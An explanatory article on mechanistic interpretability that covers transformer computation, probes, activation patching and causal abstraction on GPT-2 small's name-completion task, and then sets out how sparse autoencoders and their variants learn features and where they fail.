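# Features, circuits and causal abstractions as units of explanation in mechanistic interpretability

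## What a language model computes and what a unit of explanation is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. Most of its current work concerns language models, which take text and predict how it continues. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions are good. Nobody writes the method the trained model uses to make those predictions, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the parameters jointly do.

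In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight in a language model, can measure every intermediate number exactly and can change any of them, yet this knowledge does not give them an understanding of the whole model. A full list of the model's multiplications would be accurate but would explain nothing to a human reader. An explanation has to group the multiplications into larger parts, and researchers disagree about what those parts should be.

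### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. The running example will be the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. They call the task of completing these sentences indirect object identification.

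The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; the example has 14. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length $d$) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

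$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Since layers only add, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. This lets researchers ask how much one part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. If a head's query at the final "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head can bring information about Mary to the position where the model makes its prediction.

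The other half of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (in the original transformer, it sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector, after $\sigma$, is a neuron.

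After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For the example task, researchers usually measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

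That figure slightly overstates the model's performance, because it compares only two tokens. The average probability of the right name was 49%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, took the model's top token from the whole vocabulary and found that GPT-2 small was right on 92% of its prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set. An explanation of the logit difference accounts for the model's preference between two names, but not for all of how it completes the sentence.

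### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token. GPT-2 small has roughly 117 million parameters, so processing the example's 14 tokens takes a little over 3 billion operations.

A backward pass starts from one chosen output number, such as the training error or the logit difference, and works back through the layers. It computes how much that number would change with a small change in each weight or each activation (any number or vector that the network computes on the way). How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* uses the chain rule to count the operations. Each weight matrix requires one product in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass. One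 of the two gives the sensitivity to the weights, and the other gives the sensitivity to the matrix's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes $4N$ operations per token, and both passes together take $6N$, the estimate of training compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A researcher who wants only the sensitivities to activations can skip the product for the weights, which reduces the backward pass to about $2N$.

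The rule leaves out the computation that compares positions with one another. With typical proportions, this computation is $T/8d$ times the rest, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the vectors. When $d$ is 8,000, the two are equal at about 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks, $N$ should count only the parameters that a token passes through.

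### Properties as directions

Early studies looked for meaning in single neurons, but found that some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads can be polysemantic too, as part of their argument against treating a network's built-in components as its natural parts. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

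Many researchers look at the activation vector as a whole and treat a property as a direction in its space. If the direction $\phi$ stands for "this name has occurred before", the inner product $\phi^\top h$ should measure how strongly the vector $h$ carries that property, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should make the model behave as if the name were a repeat. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation. It has considerable experimental support, but some networks are known to represent things along a curve or through the interaction of several directions.

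Two simple tools rest on the idea. A linear probe reads a property from activations:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

The researcher collects activations from many labelled prompts and fits the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. A steering vector $v$ changes behaviour instead. The usual recipe subtracts the average activation on prompts without the property from the average on prompts with it, and then adds the result during a forward pass with some strength $\alpha$:

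$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Once $w$ or $v$ exists, using it at one position takes on the order of $d$ operations, which is tiny beside $2N$.

Probing has a history of overstated results. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. A standard remedy is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy, which corrects for what the probe can learn by itself. Even with this correction, the activations may contain a property that no later part of the network uses. To show that the network uses the property, one has to intervene on the network and observe how its output changes.

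### Ablation and activation patching

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, base such experiments on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if it would have occurred with the cause and would not have occurred without it. They use the word mediator for any intermediate part $z$ that carries an influence from input to output. Its indirect effect on a measure $m$, such as the logit difference, is

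$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $z_1$ is the value that $z$ takes naturally on the input $x$, and $\mathrm{do}$ means that the experimenter forces the value $z_2$. The input and the weights stay the same, so any change in $m$ comes from the change in $z$. Observation alone cannot isolate a cause in this way. In every sentence of the Mary and John type the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause, so an activation that tracks repetition will correlate with subjecthood just as well.

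Ablation, the cruder of the two basic interventions, overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the usual average. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes it as one forward pass on a source prompt, one on a target prompt, and a third on the target prompt with a single activation copied from the source run. If the output moves towards the source prompt's answer, that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

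The other prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the options for a nearly identical sentence, and the options below are adapted to the example.

| Other prompt | What differs from the original | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | One name | Where the model holds the names |
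| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer, and its place in the sentence | Parts that track either of these |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer, but not its place | Parts that track who the answer is |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | No name occurs twice | Parts that depend on the repetition |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | All the names | Every part that matters, as a final check |

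What copying an activation between runs tests also depends on the direction. Copying it from an altered prompt's run into the original run tests whether the activation is necessary for the answer, while copying it from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. If a part C responds only when A and B are both intact, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but repairing only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, repairing one restores the behaviour, but damaging only one does not break it. Wang and colleagues found something like this second arrangement in GPT-2 small, where backup heads supply the name when the heads that normally do so are knocked out.

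Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions between places. If A feeds B, patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A unchanged, so neither patch shows what a given change to B does once A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate that, for idealised linear connections and polynomial hypotheses up to degree three, single patches miss 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space with two sites and 71.4% with five. They then changed two connected heads together in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. With the later head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This interaction was small, but the paper treats the result as exploratory, and it may not hold for other pairs of heads.

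### Three questions and three units

The example raises three questions: what the model represents about the text (for instance, that "John" has occurred twice or that "Mary" came first), which parts of the network produce the answer, and which algorithm the network follows. Answering one does not answer the others. A probe can show that the model represents "John" as a repeat, but not which head wrote that information. Similarly, listing the heads involved does not show what they pass to one another.

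Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads and proposed an algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that occur more than once, and outputs the one that is left. They also described the task with another rule, which is to predict the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Both rules give the same result on their sentences. The rules differ when Alice gives the drink, because the repetition rule keeps Alice as a candidate and the subject rule excludes her. Accuracy on the usual prompts therefore can't show which rule the network uses.

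A unit of explanation is the kind of part whose role an explanation describes. In research on features, the unit is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. In research on circuits, it is a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. In causal abstraction, it is a variable in a simpler algorithm, such as "the position of the repeated name". Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether the algorithm matches the network. These interventions set the variable, in both the algorithm and the network, to the value it takes on another input.

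These units can overlap, since a circuit can have features as its nodes and a variable can correspond to a direction. They differ more in where the researcher starts. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish starting with components and looking for their roles from starting with roles and looking for components. Most work on circuits and learned features takes the first approach, while causal abstraction is closer to the second.

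Whatever the unit, an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it should match what the model itself computes. The word has a weaker and a stronger sense, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate them. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that explanation and model give the same outputs. For circuits, the *MIB* benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores it as

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

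where $m(\mathcal{N})$ is the logit difference of the whole network, $m(\mathcal{C})$ the difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference after ablating everything. If the whole network gave 3.56, the empty circuit 0 and a proposed circuit 2.67, the circuit would score 0.75.

Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. The values that the explanation predicts at each layer should agree with the model's activations there. This kind of faithfulness would settle which of the two rules GPT-2 small follows, but it is much harder to test. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) explains that researchers must divide the model into meaningful components before they can compare steps. The choice of unit therefore comes before the test and partly determines what the test can find.

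## Sparse features: how they are defined and learned

To find features, researchers try to write each activation vector at a given point in the model as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, called a dictionary. They hope that each direction represents one property of the text. They assume that networks represent properties as directions, that there are more properties than neurons, that only a few properties are present at once, and that an algorithm can therefore recover the directions from activations alone.

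### Why a dictionary might exist

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a vector that represents several properties as

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of property $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. They expect networks to work this way because a layer multiplies its input by a matrix before it does anything nonlinear, so a neuron can pick out a direction in one step. They also cite a well-known result about word vectors: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The property itself can be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear.

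A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks use these extra directions and tolerate some confusion between them. This would explain why a single neuron can respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports.

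Such neurons are weak evidence for superposition, though, because training can produce them without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty and otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts. When they trained real models with activations too sparse for superposition, polysemantic neurons remained.

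Sparsity is easier to accept, since most words in a large body of text have nothing to do with any particular person or topic. It also makes it possible in principle to recover the strengths from the vector. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) cites a standard result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. If at most $K$ of $N$ strengths are non-zero and the directions are suitably spread out, a vector with $M$ entries is enough to recover the strengths when $M$ exceeds a constant times $K\log(N/K)$. For a million properties with 50 present, $K\ln(N/K)$ is about 500. Language models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

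Superposition is useful only when properties are sparse, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) bases a method on this. The method looks for a set of directions that can reconstruct every activation vector as a sparse combination. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and Olshausen and Field studied it in 1997 in work on vision.

### Three features in two dimensions

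The smallest useful case of superposition has three features and a vector with two entries. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a matrix compresses the strengths to $h = Wx$, and the same matrix reads them back as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose that the three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and that $b$ is zero. The inner products between the directions are then

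$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse, which is how Elhage and colleagues define superposition. The table shows what the model does to three inputs.

| Active features | Stored vector $h$ | Read-out before ReLU | Read-out after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
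| First and second | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0)$ |
| All three | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |

When only one feature is active, the model reconstructs it perfectly, because the feature's interference with the others is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are active, each weakens the other and the model reconstructs both at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out.

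Whether this is better than dropping a feature depends on how often the features are active together. If each has strength 1 on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for giving two features perpendicular directions and dropping the third. If each feature is active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.50, so dropping one is better.

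Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained toy models with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, the model kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, toy models never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far these results apply to real networks. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) later argued in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that related interference in the weights is a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not only on one prompt.

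The half-strength result comes from the read-out, since the stored vector is unambiguous. If at most two features are active and no strength is negative, only the first two features at strength 1 give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A method that searched for the sparsest fit would find this combination. A single matrix followed by a ReLU cannot recover the right combination for every such input, which matters for the tool researchers use in practice.

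### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, its latents. The model itself stays fixed. Researchers run it on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors from one place in it, and pass each vector $x$ through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

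The encoder computes one number for each latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. The activation function $\sigma$, originally ReLU, sets many of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by that latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

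The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector, and the second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025), a high $\lambda$ loses information, while a low one leaves many latents active and makes them harder to interpret. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

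Take a vector with two entries, $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, and an SAE with three latents whose directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and the decoder's bias zero. With suitable numbers in the encoder, the first step is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1.5 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ -0.2 \\ 1.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

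The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so only the third latent is active. The decoder returns $1.9 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52)$. The squared error is $0.06^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.01$, the penalty is $0.2 \times 1.9 = 0.38$, and the loss is 0.39. The first two latents could rebuild $x$ exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.56. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the solution with one latent.

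Training with an L1 penalty also makes activations systematically too small, an error known as shrinkage. At an activation of 2.0, the third latent would rebuild $x$ perfectly, but the loss would be 0.40, slightly more than at 1.9.

Researchers have to interpret the latents themselves, because this procedure does not assign them meanings. They usually read the passages on which a latent is most active and describe what those passages have in common. They may also check which output tokens the latent's direction makes more likely.

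Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning but chose the SAE, with its simple encoder, partly because it scales to billions of vectors and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. O'Neill and Klindt proved that an encoder with one matrix and one nonlinearity must sometimes fail to recover the correct feature strengths, even where compressed sensing shows that recovery is possible. In their simulations, which had eight dimensions and 16 features with three active at once, an encoder with an extra hidden layer did better. A researcher who wants only features that the model's next layer could access may still prefer the simpler encoder.

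### TopK and JumpReLU

Most later variants are designed to select which latents are active without distorting how active they are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK activation function keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. In the example, with $k = 1$ and no bias, the third latent gets its full activation of 2.0. The researcher also sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) still cites shrinkage as the reason for using TopK.

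TopK activates the same number of latents for every vector, however little information the vector contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the largest activations across a batch, so $k$ is only the average number of active latents per vector. With $k = 32$, this gave a lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept a penalty but gave each latent a threshold $\theta$:

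$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the encoder in the example has no bias and receives the vector $(1, 0)$, which is the first latent's direction. The third latent's score is 0.6, a false positive that ReLU does not remove. A bias of −0.6 would remove it, but would also reduce the correct score of 2.0 on the earlier vector to 1.4. A threshold of 1 would remove the 0.6 and leave the 2.0 unchanged.

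The JumpReLU penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, so it causes no shrinkage. Because this count changes in jumps, ordinary gradients don't show which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate a gradient from inputs whose scores fall close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

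### The first dictionaries

The two founding papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, appeared in September and October 2023. In the second, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents, including some that respond to Arabic script and others that respond to DNA sequences. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%.

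In 2024 researchers moved to commercial models. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but according to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, only 12 million were alive, meaning they still became active on some inputs. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that reactivates inactive latents, which left only 7% of the latents dead.

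The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on a measure similar to the one on which Bricken and colleagues' dictionary scored 79%. However, when its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The percentage is high because the baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions.

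### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, excludes too much, since a model of proteins might learn a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised. They preferred the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, although they called it slightly circular. This definition is also hard to apply to the network being studied, since the larger one may not exist.

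Researchers use "feature" to mean a human concept, a direction, a latent or whatever the network uses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) separate these meanings with an experiment in *A is for Absorption*. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained linear probes to read those letters from its activations. One SAE latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short".

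| Meaning of "feature" | Check on the word "short" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human concept | Does the word start with S? | Yes |
| Direction | Does the probe detect the S? | Yes |
| Latent | Is the "starts with S" latent active? | No |
| What the network uses | Does the S direction affect the answer? | Yes |

A different latent, active on forms of the word "short", carried the information. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating this latent strongly affected the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

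### Absorption and splitting

Chanin and colleagues call this failure feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is present too. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Two latents, one for each feature, would need a total activation of 2 to represent the word, whereas one latent pointing halfway between them needs only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The SAE can therefore reduce its loss by switching off the "starts with S" latent on "short" and adding that feature's direction to the latent for "short".

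Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a case and reproduced it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction. An SAE can therefore fail to recover features even if they are linear and sparse. The researchers also detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

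Feature splitting is a less serious problem. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All three can be useful, and few people would have thought to look for the last. With 16,384 latents, they found many more. If the number of base64 features depends on the size of the dictionary, it is unclear how many the model has.

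Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. The training objective cannot identify that set by itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give each vector its own latent, which would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure. Counting feature splits also requires a convention. Chanin and colleagues count a split when adding a latent to a small probe raises the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by more than 0.03. They chose that threshold by inspecting examples, and *Tree SAE* (2026) adopts it.

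The SAE can also merge properties that the model keeps separate. If the first entry of the vector in the worked example stands for "red" and the second for "triangle", the loss favours the third latent, "red triangle", even when the model uses colour and shape separately.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a variant to reduce these distortions. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m$, from small to large. The main part of the loss is

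$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The first few have to rebuild every vector without help from the rest, so they tend to learn general properties. In a model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had acquired its own. In a Matryoshka SAE, switching off the general latent on "Lily" would spoil the smaller reconstructions, in which the "Lily" latent is unavailable.

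Bussmann and colleagues measured much less absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka training does not remove the problem completely. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs. They retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times, each time carrying over the ones that contributed most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Because they selected from only the most general latents, 197 is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

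### Features with more than one dimension

All of these methods give each latent a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to have several dimensions and define when it can be split into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while different breeds of dog would rarely occur together.

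A circle is the standard example. Its two coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually non-zero. An SAE could represent the circle with two directions, but the sparsity penalty discourages keeping both latents active, so it tends to learn many latents pointing to different places on the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for circles by grouping latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles when adding days or months. They revised the superposition hypothesis to describe a vector as a sum of irreducible features, each with a few dimensions of its own.

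Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because phrases about early or late hours shift a day's position towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They confirmed the shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one or two hours. In ordinary text, the activations formed seven clusters, with few activations between them.

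On this evidence, the weekday circle has seven meaningful positions, and no one has identified anything that the points between them represent. A dictionary with one latent per day would then lose no intermediate values, but it would leave out the order of the days, which the models seem to use in their arithmetic.

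## Whether learned features are the model's own variables

The weekday circle shows that a dictionary can describe activations well and still leave out something the model uses. Researchers have made two claims about SAE latents. The stronger claim is that the latents are the variables the model computes with, so a good enough dictionary would list the model's own concepts. The weaker claim is that the latents usefully describe the activations.

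If the latents are the model's own variables, separate training runs should find the same ones, an SAE should recover features that experimenters plant in artificial data, and a trained dictionary should clearly beat a random one. If the latents are a useful description, they should help people do some tasks better than simpler methods do. Either claim could be true without the other, because a crude description can be useful, and a perfectly accurate latent may add nothing if an ordinary probe can read the same property.

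### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which training then adjusts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the final dictionary depends on the starting point. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Since latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

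Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Many of the unshared latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10.

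A defender of SAEs could reply that the model has more features than either dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different part of the full list. The simplest version of this reply, in which each run picks features at random from one list, is unlikely given results from nine SAEs trained on Pythia. If any two runs shared 42% of their latents, only about 1% of the latents in one SAE would be missing from all eight others ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), but Paulo and Belrose found about 35%. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, although they should cover more of any fixed list. The reply could still be right if some features are much harder to learn than others. In its favour, the latents that were active most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap.

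SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had more features in common across runs than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap. But overlap does not prove that a dictionary is correct, because two runs can share a distortion such as absorption.

### Planted features and random dictionaries

To measure correctness directly, an experimenter needs activations with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per vector. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. In the BatchTopK dictionary,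 only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, meaning that their squared error was about a third of the error from always guessing the average vector.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. Each of the four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

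A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. However, the exact recovery rates may not carry over to language models. By the compressed-sensing estimate given earlier, 20 active features out of 3,200 require a constant times $20\ln(160) \approx 100$ dimensions, and the artificial vectors had exactly 100. For an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents out of 73,728, the estimate is the same constant times about 980, and that model's vectors have 2,304 entries. The artificial problem was harder because it had fewer dimensions relative to the estimate, but easier because its features occurred independently and so could not cause absorption. TopK did best on the artificial data even though it was the less stable architecture in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, which is another reason not to treat stability as a measure of correctness.

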